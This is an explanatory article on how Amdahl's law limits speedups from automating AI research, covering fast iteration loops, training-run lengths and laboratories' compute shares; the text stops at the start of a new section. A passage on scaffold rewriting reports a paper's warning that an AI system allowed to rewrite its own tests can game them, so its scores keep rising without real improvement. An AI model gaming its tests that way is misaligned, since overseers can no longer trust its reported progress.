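# Amdahl's Law and the Speed of Automated AI Research: Fast Experiments, Slow Training Runs

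## What are the fast and slow loops of AI research, and what is Amdahl's law?

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People collect data, devise training methods, write code, run experiments and build tools for the finished models to use. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. According to *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase that May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

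How much such automation can speed up AI progress as a whole depends partly on how long each step of research takes. Some steps take minutes, but training a new large model takes months, and an assistant that writes code ten times faster does not by itself shorten that wait. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, when only part of a process speeds up, the rest limits the overall speedup. People agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how large the slow part of AI research is and whether it has to stay slow.

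The answer matters to forecasters because someone who thinks automation will double the pace of research will expect a given future system to arrive years later than someone who thinks the gain will be a hundredfold. It matters to everyone else because faster progress leaves people less time to notice, understand and respond to new capabilities, as *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of experts.

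### From a changed prompt to a new model

Suppose a researcher notices that a coding assistant often reports a bug as fixed when it is not. She thinks the assistant would do better if it first wrote a test that reproduces the bug. She could act on that idea in several ways, some of which take far longer than others.

The quickest way to improve an AI assistant is to change the software around the model and leave the model itself alone. A large language model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. The software around it is called the scaffold, or harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an AI agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the parameters and Σ is the scaffold, and divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that connects them. For example, a researcher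 might add a line to the prompt, give the assistant a tool for running tests, try the new version on a hundred old bugs, and keep it if more of its fixes work. This takes minutes to hours, and she can undo it just as fast. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and more reversible than parameter changes, but also more dependent on context.

The prompt helps, but a model might do better still if it picked up the habit in training. To test this with little compute, the researcher trains one small model on examples that include tests and another on examples that do not, then compares them. A small experiment like this takes hours to days, and some take much less. Fortune (2026) reported on a trial by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who left a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes,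 and found 20 changes that improved the training time. The same changes sped up the training of a larger, though still fairly small, model by 11%. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), which builds on Karpathy's set-up, breaks the cycle into four steps: propose a change to the training settings, train, evaluate, and keep or discard the change. It also adds a second loop around the first, in which the same language model reads the code that runs the search, looks for bottlenecks and writes new search methods.

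AI systems have become very good at work where the goal is fixed in advance. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup, since it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

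If the small experiment succeeds, the researcher can train an existing large model further. She might fine-tune it on a few thousand worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This takes roughly days to weeks. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), the research organisation Forethought noted that this phase was growing longer and more central to what models can do, but was still far shorter than the original training.

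That leaves the new large model, which is trained from scratch. Its parameters start with no knowledge in them, and a large data centre spends months adjusting them to useful values using enormous quantities of text and other data. The recipe for this run includes the researcher's idea about tests and everything else her colleagues have learned since the last run. A companion note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), puts such a run at about three months and the gap between frontier releases at one to two years. These are rough figures that need checking against measured training times.

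A *fast loop* is a cycle of trying changes and keeping improvements that doesn't require a new large training run. Examples include changing prompts and tools, running small experiments and further training an existing model. The *slow loop* is the cycle that ends in a new large model trained from scratch. The dividing line is a convention, and a long period of further training falls close to it. Writers tend to use "self-improvement" for both loops. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds the term applied to a model that revises its own answer, to training on self-generated data, to agents that rewrite their own code and to systems that conduct AI research on their own.

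### Why the loops are nested

Between one large training run and the next, researchers can repeat the fast loops thousands of times, all on the same trained model. *HELIX* (2026) describes a method for improving a model and its harness together, with "two coupled feedback timescales". Within a task, the harness supplies the model with context, carries out its actions and returns the results. Across rounds, HELIX uses the record of those tasks to update the model and rebuild the set of harnesses. This outer cycle is quicker than a new large training run because it updates an existing model, but it is still a slower loop with a fast one inside it.

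The trained model affects how much fast iterations can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares the model to a pair of hands and the scaffold to the workshop they work in. A better scaffold gets more out of the same model, up to a point. *SIA* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to improve scaffolds automatically and finds that the edits mostly tidy up the engineering (how the scaffold reads the model's output, when it retries) and rarely produce specialist reasoning that the underlying model could not have produced under any prompt. If that holds generally, the researcher's first few prompt changes will help a lot, later ones will help less, and eventually she will reach *saturation*, where further fast-loop iterations on the same trained model add almost nothing.

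A new model gives the fast loops new things to work on. It may write the test without being told to, which makes the old prompt unnecessary, and it may succeed with a tool that its predecessor could never use properly.

It is unclear how much a fixed model limits the fast loops. *Audit the Scaffold* hypothesizes that rewriting the scaffold can keep enlarging the set of changes an agent can reach, even while the model stays frozen. Coding agents level off in the available data, but human programmers did too before AI tools existed, so the paper does not take this as proof that a fixed set of reachable changes is the cause.

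The fast loops also influence the slow one. A better training method found in a small experiment has its full effect only when somebody trains a large model with it, and that model must be ready for use before it can speed up the next round of research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this delay mathematically as the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. Better prompts and tools avoid most of the delay because researchers can apply them to the current model immediately.

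### Amdahl's law

Take a process that originally lasts one unit of time. Let *p* be the share of that time that can be sped up, and let *s* be how many times faster that share becomes. The part that speeds up now takes p/s, the rest still takes 1 − p, and the overall speedup *S* is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, p/s can only shrink towards zero. S therefore approaches 1/(1 − p) and can never exceed it.

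For example, if a commute consists of a 45-minute bus ride and a 15-minute walk, p is 0.75. A new bus lane that makes the bus three times as fast would cut the ride to 15 minutes and the whole commute from 60 minutes to 30, so the commute would be only twice as fast. Even if the bus ride took no time, the commuter would still walk for 15 minutes, and the commute would be 4 times as fast as it was originally, which is 1/(1 − 0.75).

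The same calculation for other values shows where the gains come from:

| Share sped up (p) | That share 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 75% | 1.6× | 3.1× | 3.9× | 4× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 2.0× | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

When half the process stays slow, going from 10 to 100 times faster on the other half adds little to the overall speedup. Shrinking the slow part from 10% to 1% raises the limit on that speedup tenfold. Any argument from the law therefore depends mostly on the estimate of p, which is easy to get wrong because p is a fraction of the *original* time. Walking took a quarter of the commute before the bus lane and half of it afterwards, so measuring the split only afterwards would give the wrong p.

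Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size and that its stages are *serial*, meaning each must finish before the next can begin, so their durations add up to the total. A commuter has to get off the bus before walking the last stretch, but a research team can perhaps start one stage before finishing the previous one.

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the underlying argument at a conference in Atlantic City in April 1967. He complained that "prophets" had claimed for over a decade that the single computer had reached its limits and that the future lay in connecting many of them. Amdahl (1967) replied that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. This housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought a special-purpose machine might reduce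 it by a factor of two, but very probably not by three.

His conclusion follows from the formula above. Halving the 40% leaves 20% of the original time, which caps the speedup at 5 times. Dividing it by three leaves about 13%, which caps it at about 7.5 times. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times, even with a separate processor for the housekeeping. He concluded that effort spent on highly parallel machines was wasted unless sequential processing improved by very nearly as much.

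*Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Amdahl's paper, contains no equations. Later writers turned his words into the formula, as Guihai Chen remarks in notes to a retyped copy. Amdahl was less pessimistic about bottlenecks than the law's reputation suggests. "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks," he wrote of the obstacles in sequential computers, but he added that engineers had cleared one after another. Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out in a caption for a 2007 reprint that the sequential part can become negligible when users take on larger problems.

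People now apply the law to AI research in more than one way. In the "Amdahl's law model" that Toner and colleagues describe, AI takes over some research activities, such as writing code and running experiments, while those it cannot automate limit overall progress. Anthropic reports an example from within the company, where human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. In the argument about training runs, the slow part is the months a data centre takes to complete a run, whoever designed it. A run can take a long time even if it uses a modest share of computing power. According to findings cited in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies use most of their research and development computing power to produce data and conduct internal research, and only the remainder for final training runs.

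### Efficiency, effective compute and the software intelligence explosion

Applying the law to AI also requires a measure of research progress. Researchers often start from *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Algorithmic efficiency* doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves. Forethought's survey cites a finding by OpenAI that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, it cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that efficiency doubled roughly every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The language-model estimate leaves out fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds, so it misses much of what the fast loops produce.

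*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles and a company repeats last year's training run on the same chips for the same number of days, the new run has twice the effective compute. The resulting model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods on twice the hardware.

Such gains raise the possibility of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI does the research and better software accelerates AI progress on a fixed stock of hardware. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including model architecture, training data and the wording of prompts. Better software makes the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, and they then find further improvements. Because this loop doesn't require building new chip factories, it could in principle run very quickly. Forethought identifies two major obstacles: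 a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of models takes months to train. Forethought expects the training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

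## How does a training run limit the speed of the whole research process?

Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months training a large model that uses everything the company has learned. It starts the next round of research when that model is ready, so a new model arrives every 12 months. These round numbers are illustrative but close to Forethought's rough estimates.

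Suppose AI makes the research ten times faster. The nine months shrink to 0.9, but the run still takes three, so the cycle lasts 3.9 months and models arrive 3.1 times as often. If research becomes 100 times faster, it takes less than three days, the cycle lasts 3.09 months and the speedup is 3.9 times. Even if research took no time, the company would wait three months for each model, so it could produce four a year instead of one. This speedup of 4 times is Amdahl's limit, 1/(1 − p), with p = 0.75.

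The first tenfold increase in research speed gets the company most of the way to that limit. The training run then takes up 77% of the cycle. Halving the run would cut the cycle to 2.4 months, making it 5 times as fast as at the start, a larger gain than any further increase in research speed could achieve.

### Why faster researchers do not shorten the run

Other parts of AI research besides training might also stay slow. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the law to the researchers' own work. The essay is about a forecast in which AI eventually speeds up AI research 2,000-fold. In the discussion below the essay, its author imagines 200 research activities, ten of which AI barely speeds up. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research as a whole can go at most 100 times faster, however good AI becomes at the other 190.

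A commenter replied that the ten activities need not stay slow. An AI that is only as good as a person at them, but works 30 times as fast, would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. According to another reply, a bottleneck argument about AI this capable has to refer directly to compute and show that better researchers cannot find a way around the shortage.

A training run is more likely to be the bottleneck than the ten activities, because the data centre's calculations take just as long when the recipe comes from an AI that thinks 30 times as fast. A cleverer recipe might need fewer calculations, which would shorten the run and change the limit it sets.

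### How saturation changes the ceiling

The example so far counts only progress from new models, but a company also makes progress between models through its fast loops. A slightly longer formula can include these gains and account for them running out.

Let *B* be the gain in capability that each new model brings and *T* the length of its training run. Between runs, researchers go through *n* fast iterations, each of which takes time *t*. Let *F* be the most that these iterations could ever add to one model, and let *k* set how quickly they use it up. After n iterations the fast loops have added F(1 − e^(−n/k)), where e is about 2.718. This is 63% of F after k iterations, 86% after 2k and 95% after 3k, so each iteration adds less than the one before. Dividing the total gain by the length of the cycle gives the rate of progress:

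rate = (B + F(1 − e^(−n/k))) / (T + nt)

To match the 12-month example, let T be 3 months and let research consist of ten iterations of 0.9 months each. Let k be 10, and let B and F both equal 1, so that the fast loops can add at most as much as a new model does. These values are illustrative, not estimates. With them, the company gains 1.63 units every 12 months, or 0.136 a month.

As research speeds up, each iteration takes less time, so it becomes worthwhile to do more of them. For each of the faster speeds, the table below uses roughly the number of iterations that gives the highest rate.

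| Research speed | Iterations per cycle | Cycle length (months) | Gain per cycle | Gain per month | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 | 12 | 1.63 | 0.136 | 1× |
| 10× | 10 | 3.9 | 1.63 | 0.418 | 3.1× |
| 100× | 29 | 3.26 | 1.94 | 0.596 | 4.4× |
| 1,000× | 51 | 3.05 | 1.99 | 0.655 | 4.8× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 4.9× |

The ceiling is (B + F)/T, or 0.667 units a month, which is 4.9 times the starting rate. Shortening the cycle from 12 months to 3 multiplies the rate by 4. The gain per cycle also rises from 1.63 to 2, a factor of 1.23, because the company can now get everything it can out of each model before training the next. If the company stuck to ten iterations, the ceiling would be exactly 4 times the starting rate.

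Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but here the job has grown. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents, cites Gustafson's law (1988) as a counterpoint, in which extra agents can do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. That helps the company only a little, because saturation makes most of the additional work nearly worthless.

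The formula can overstate how much the fast loops contribute, because it assumes that their gains last when a new model replaces the old one. Gains from a tool that any model can use do last, but gains from a prompt that corrects one model's recurring mistake may not. If none of the gains lasted, long-run progress would come from B alone and the ceiling would fall back to 4 times.

An iteration can't really take no time, either. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some of their calculations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they can shorten each experiment only so far. In the example, if an iteration could never take less than a day, the maximum speedup would be about 3.7 times.

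With the starting values, the formula implies that the company would do best to skip research and train one model after another. It would then gain one unit every three months, or 0.333 a month, more than twice the 0.136 it gains by doing research. This happens because the formula assigns every new model the full gain B, even if nobody has found anything new to put into it. The example makes sense only if a run needs the ten iterations to produce any gain.

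### The four premises

The ceiling of 4.9 times rests on four premises:

1. Research and training take turns.
2. A training run has a fixed length.
3. Fast-loop gains are finite.
4. Each training run brings a fixed gain.

These claims are about AI research and are not part of Amdahl's law. How the limit changes depends on which one is false.

The assumption that research and training take turns is the easiest to doubt. Forethought also makes it in a simple model, but acknowledges that software progress can continue while the next model trains. If research for one model fully overlaps with training of the previous one, the cycle lasts as long as the longer stage. In the example, that would be nine months before automation and three months after it.

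The speedup is therefore 3 times, lower than before because the company was already saving time by overlapping the stages. The maximum is still four models a year, but the company reaches it sooner. Once research is three times faster, it takes three months, as long as the run, and speeding it up further produces no additional models.

To finish more than four models a year, the company would have to train several at once. With three runs going and a new one starting every month, it could finish 12 a year. But each run would start before the previous two had finished, so it could not benefit from those models' discoveries. Staggering the runs would therefore produce more models, but each would still take three months to train before it could help build a better one.

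Shortening the training run raises the ceiling in proportion. If a run took one month instead of three, infinitely fast research would produce 12 models a year, and the ceiling in the saturation example would rise from 4.9 to 14.7 times. One way to shorten the run is to use better algorithms to train an equally capable model in less time, but this gives up some of the improvement those algorithms could have brought.

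If runs keep getting shorter, there may be no limit to the number of models. Suppose research takes no time and each run takes half as long as the last (3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, and so on). The total never exceeds six months, so in theory an infinite number of runs would fit into that time. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time to go around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero, and that recent models of an intelligence explosion have neglected this time. In practice, the halving would have to stop at some point. Training runs have serial depth, as small experiments do, and Trammell expects only technological advances, such as faster chips, to compress it.

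The premise that fast-loop gains are finite also matters because without it the company might not need new models. Suppose the gains never shrink, so that every fast iteration adds 0.1 units, as the first ones do in the example. The starting rate would be 0.167 units a month. If research became 100 times faster, the company could complete 111 iterations a month and gain 11.1 units, about 67 times the starting rate. It would do best never to stop for a training run, so the length of the run would not affect its progress.

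Each extra iteration could also add less than the one before without the total ever reaching a ceiling. If the total gain from the fast loops grows with the logarithm of the number of iterations, every tenfold increase in iterations adds about the same amount. With F ln(1 + n/k) in place of the saturating term in the example, going from 100 to 1,000 times faster research adds roughly 0.6 units a month, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. So a company could see steady gains from its fast loops and still find that making them ten times faster achieves less than it had hoped.

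Which of these cases is realistic may depend on whether the fast loop can rewrite its own scaffold. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, a loop that only draws new attempts from the same model and scaffold has a built-in limit on how far it can improve. The paper also warns that a system allowed to rewrite its own tests can learn to game them, in which case its score would keep rising after it had stopped improving.

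### Cycles per year and progress per year

If each training run can bring a larger gain than the last, progress can accelerate even though models arrive no more often. Progress per year is the number of cycles per year multiplied by the gain per cycle. If the company trains one model at a time, a three-month run limits it to four cycles per year but doesn't limit the gain per cycle.

Suppose research takes almost no time and each training run takes three months, so a company trains four models a year. The first model brings a gain of 1 unit, and each later model brings twice the gain of the one before, because better AI researchers have found more improvements to put into it. The company gains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units in the first year and 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 240 in the second. Progress accelerates, but release dates alone would not show it because a new model still comes out every three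 months.

AI could increase the gain per cycle by improving the quality of research as well as its speed. In an example from the forecast discussed in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, researchers spend half their time implementing experiments, and AI does not speed up that work. Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 2 times. But if AI is much better at choosing which experiments to run, the same hours of implementation produce more progress, and the overall speedup can exceed 2 times. The essay accepts that some gains of this kind are possible but doubts that they can support speedups in the thousands, because AI research involves many different activities and excellence at one does not make up for weakness at all the others.

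The fast loops can also affect the gain from the next update to a model. *HELIX* improves a model together with the software around it. That software determines both how well the model does its current tasks and what experience is available for the next update. B and F, which are separate quantities in the formula, then become linked, because work on the current model can make the next one better.

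Even when gains compound like this, the training run still limits how quickly they compound. Burtsev models the feedback with two main quantities. The first, τ, is the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive, including the time for training, testing and deployment. The second, a reproduction number R, compares how strongly an improvement feeds back into research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, improvements grow from one cycle to the next.

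Anything growing at a steady rate λ multiplies by e^(λτ) over one delay. In Burtsev's model that factor can approach R as research throughput increases, but cannot exceed it. Setting the two equal gives the maximum growth rate:

λ = ln R / τ

If R is 2 and the delay is three months, improvements can at most double every three months, or grow 16-fold in a year. If the delay is six months, they can grow at most fourfold in a year. Extra researchers, human or artificial, bring growth closer to this maximum but cannot raise the maximum while R and the delay stay the same. This is the nearest equivalent to Amdahl's limit when gains compound, but it limits only the growth rate, so total progress can still become enormous.

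Burtsev's scenarios show that a fixed delay need not prevent a very fast transition from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence. He sets the delay, τ, at half a year and marks a threshold for each. Without feedback from AI to AI research, his model takes 72 years to get from the first threshold to the second. With the strongest feedback he tries, it takes 0.45 years, which is less than a single delay. By the time the model reaches the first threshold, earlier improvements have already made research so productive that it can cross the gap before another full delay has passed. He chose the thresholds and feedback strength for illustration, so the 0.45 years is not a forecast.

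Growth also depends on whether R stays constant. In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as a research paradigm nears its limit, so R eventually falls below 1 and improvements stop amplifying. A new architecture or training method can then raise the limit and start the process again. If R kept rising, growth could be faster than exponential even with runs of fixed length. It still could not become infinite by a particular date, because any finite period contains a finite number of cycles, each with a finite gain. Ord describes this kind of growth as important but neglected.

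*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how strong the feedback is today. It examines how much a one-unit increase in the capabilities of current models raises the capabilities of the next generation. The answer would not tell us how many months a generation takes. The paper calculates that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or training compute, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

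Their rough estimate for the period since the launch of coding agents is about 9%. On these numbers, AI speeds up research but does not yet produce self-sustaining acceleration, so the company whose gains double with every model illustrates what could happen rather than what is happening now. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find that the return has been increasing lately, and do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

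## How long do training runs take, and how much of a development cycle do they fill?

The fourfold limit on speedup in the earlier examples comes from two round numbers, a three-month training run and a 12-month development cycle. Developers and outside researchers have published enough about training runs to check the first number. The second is harder to check because companies announce when they release a model but rarely say when they started training it or whether they trained it from scratch.

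### Run lengths

One of the fullest public accounts covers Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and training logs along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining, in which the model learns from trillions of words of text, took 9.5 days on half the cluster and another 35 days on all of it. Two short stages, one on higher-quality data and one on long documents, added two and a half days. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took the remaining nine days. The team tried several settings at each of these later stages and lost at least a day to an unstable cluster.

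The 56 days do not include the earlier research. The team had worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the large model.

Other developers give GPU-hours, the number of chips (GPUs) multiplied by the hours each one ran. Dividing that total by the number of chips gives the run's length in hours. For the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips, which is 1,361 hours, or 57 days. Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, took about 6 million GPU-hours on 4,096 chips, or 61 days. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, the guide lists 2.1 million GPU-hours but no number of chips, so the run could have lasted 85 days on 1,024 chips or 21 days on 4,096.

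The division is accurate only if every chip worked on the run from start to finish. It gives 40 days for Olmo 3's pretraining, which actually took 44.5 days because half the cluster did not work on the first part of the run.

Larger models have taken longer. Epoch AI has collected the training times of notable models published up to July 2025, and a few of them show how run lengths have changed. Training compute is in FLOP, the number of individual calculations:

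| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

The six models in the collection that used at least 10²⁵ FLOP each trained for between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so its developer, xAI, must have used more and faster chips.

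Training runs for notable models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI finds a faster rate of about 1.4 a year, based on 38 models that were each among the five largest when released. But most of the growth for the very largest models seems to have come before GPT-4. If run lengths had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about six months to train.

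OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may be an exception. Epoch AI estimates that its training run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024, and used 40,000 to 100,000 chips. The estimate comes from outside OpenAI and is based partly on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona.

Tom Davidson's estimate of about three months per training run, from the Forethought note of March 2025, therefore fits the largest models well and is a little high for the open ones. His estimate of one to two years between frontier models is harder to reconcile with the releases that followed.

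### What a release date leaves out

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. Smaller releases are much more frequent. Epoch AI lists about a dozen models and updates that OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. If each had needed its own three-month training run, OpenAI would have had to keep about three runs going all year.

OpenAI almost certainly did not do a separate long training run for each of the dozen releases, because many of them shared a base model. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its o-series reasoning models, such as o1, by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini further, using 1% to 30% of the original models' training compute. One long run can therefore be the basis for several releases.

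After releasing Olmo 3, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, has a new version number and better scores but uses the same pretraining as Olmo 3.

A company can release a new model without ever pretraining one from scratch. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning. A count of releases would therefore include a new model in March 2026, although Moonshot AI did the original pretraining run.

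A higher version number doesn't imply a bigger training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 once experiments are included. OpenAI could have used less compute by training a smaller model from scratch or by training an older one further. Release dates also lag behind training runs. If GPT-4.5 finished training in September 2024, it was released about five months later.

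The relevant cycle for Amdahl's limit runs from one model trained from scratch to the next. For GPT-4.5, the limit depends heavily on which earlier model counts as the previous one. If it is GPT-4, which came out about 23 months earlier, a training run of 90 to 165 days fills 13% to 23% of the cycle and limits the speedup to between 4.3 and 7.9 times. If it is GPT-4o, which came out about nine and a half months before GPT-4.5, the same run fills 31% to 57% of the cycle and the limit falls to between 1.8 and 3.2 times.

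Olmo's development cycle is easier to date. The Allen Institute released its previous 32-billion-parameter model in March 2025 and Olmo 3 in November, about 250 days apart. The 56-day training run took up 22% of that time, so speeding up all the other work could make the cycle at most 4.5 times faster. But this is one small non-profit, and a company with far more chips and staff may divide its time quite differently.

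### How laboratories divide their compute

Financial records also show how much of a company's computing power goes to final training runs, and the share looks small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

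The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024.

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those totals with estimates of what the companies' published models had cost to train. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU-hours for Olmo 3 directly and found that final runs used 1.49 million out of 8.34 million, or about 18%. *Environmental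 Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports an even lower share for the speech model Moshi.

| Developer or project | Share of compute for final runs | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Spending |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | Spending |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | Spending |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours |
| Moshi | under 4% | Compute |

These estimates are less precise than their decimal places imply. About 40% of the MiniMax estimate for final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share for final runs to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during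 a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation.

Final runs took up a larger share of older projects. The Moshi study cites 31% for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, although that figure covers only part of the project. It cites two thirds for an earlier generation of OLMo models, but Morrison and colleagues, who include the lead author of that earlier analysis, put the share at about half. They say it fell to 18% because training now involves more stages, each of which needs its own experiments. In Olmo 3, experiments took up 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pretraining and over 91% for every stage of post-training.

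OpenAI may have changed how it splits its compute since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and nobody outside knows how it will divide the research portion. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these estimates for their model of AI progress, note that it is also unclear what makes up the experimental compute. They found no data on how much compute companies use to run AI models that do research.

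### Why a share of compute is not a share of time

In Amdahl's law, p is a share of elapsed time. OpenAI's 10% is not, so putting it into the formula doesn't show that research can go 10 times faster before the training run limits it.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and gives 10% of a year's chip-hours to one final run. It could use all its chips for 36.5 days, and the run would fill 10% of the year. It could use 40,000 chips for three months, and the run would fill a quarter of the year. Or it could use 10,000 chips all year. All three options use the same number of chip-hours, but Amdahl's Law limits the overall speedup to 10 times in the first and 4 times in the second. In the third, all the research takes place while the model trains, so there is no separate research stage to speed up.

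GPT-4.5 was probably closer to the second case. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, its training run took up between 25% and 45% of 2024, although all of OpenAI's final runs together used only about a tenth of the company's research compute.

The later stages of training can run for a long time on few chips. Olmo 3.1's extra reinforcement learning lasted 21 days, 60% as long as the main 35-day stretch of pretraining, but used only 13% as many GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of waiting because the model's attempts at each task can be long, averaging over 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues found that generating the attempts took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and that the chips assigned to training sat idle about 75% of the time.

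If a company's number of chips stays constant, final runs must fill at least as large a share of the time as they do of the compute, because a run cannot use more chips than the company has. For example, if final runs take 10% of the chip-hours, at least one must be in progress for at least 10% of the time. For a company that trains one model at a time and does its research between runs, the limit on the overall speedup from faster research is therefore at most 10 times, and it could be much lower because final runs may fill much more than 10% of the time.

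### Which limits fit the evidence

The table shows how far apart models trained from scratch would have to be for a run to fill a given share of the cycle, assuming that research and training take turns:

| Run's share of the cycle | Limit on speedup | Gap between models, two-month run | Gap between models, three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10× | 20 months | 30 months |
| 25% | 4× | 8 months | 12 months |
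| 50% | 2× | 4 months | 6 months |

The public evidence doesn't rule out any of the three shares. A 25% share is a reasonable middle guess because it matches the shorter of Davidson's two gaps and is close to the Olmo figure. A 10% share looks low for the largest models, since a three-month run would then imply 30 months between models, longer than even Davidson's two-year gap. It would suit a developer with two-month runs and a new model every 20 months. A 50% share would fit OpenAI in 2025 if GPT-5 was a new model trained from scratch in about three months, but the company has published nothing that settles whether it was.

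A three-month training run would allow a 100-fold speedup only if it filled just 1% of the cycle, which would put 25 years between models. Even a 20-fold speedup would require a gap of five years. So anyone who expects automation to speed up the whole cycle 20-fold or more has to argue that training runs will get shorter, or that progress will stop depending on them.

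## Is the bottleneck human work, waiting time or scarce compute?

Suppose a team has 100 ideas to test. Its researchers spend ten days designing the experiments and interpreting the results. Each experiment takes a day and uses a tenth of the company's research chips, so ten can run at once. Running all 100 takes another ten days, which brings the project to 20 days.

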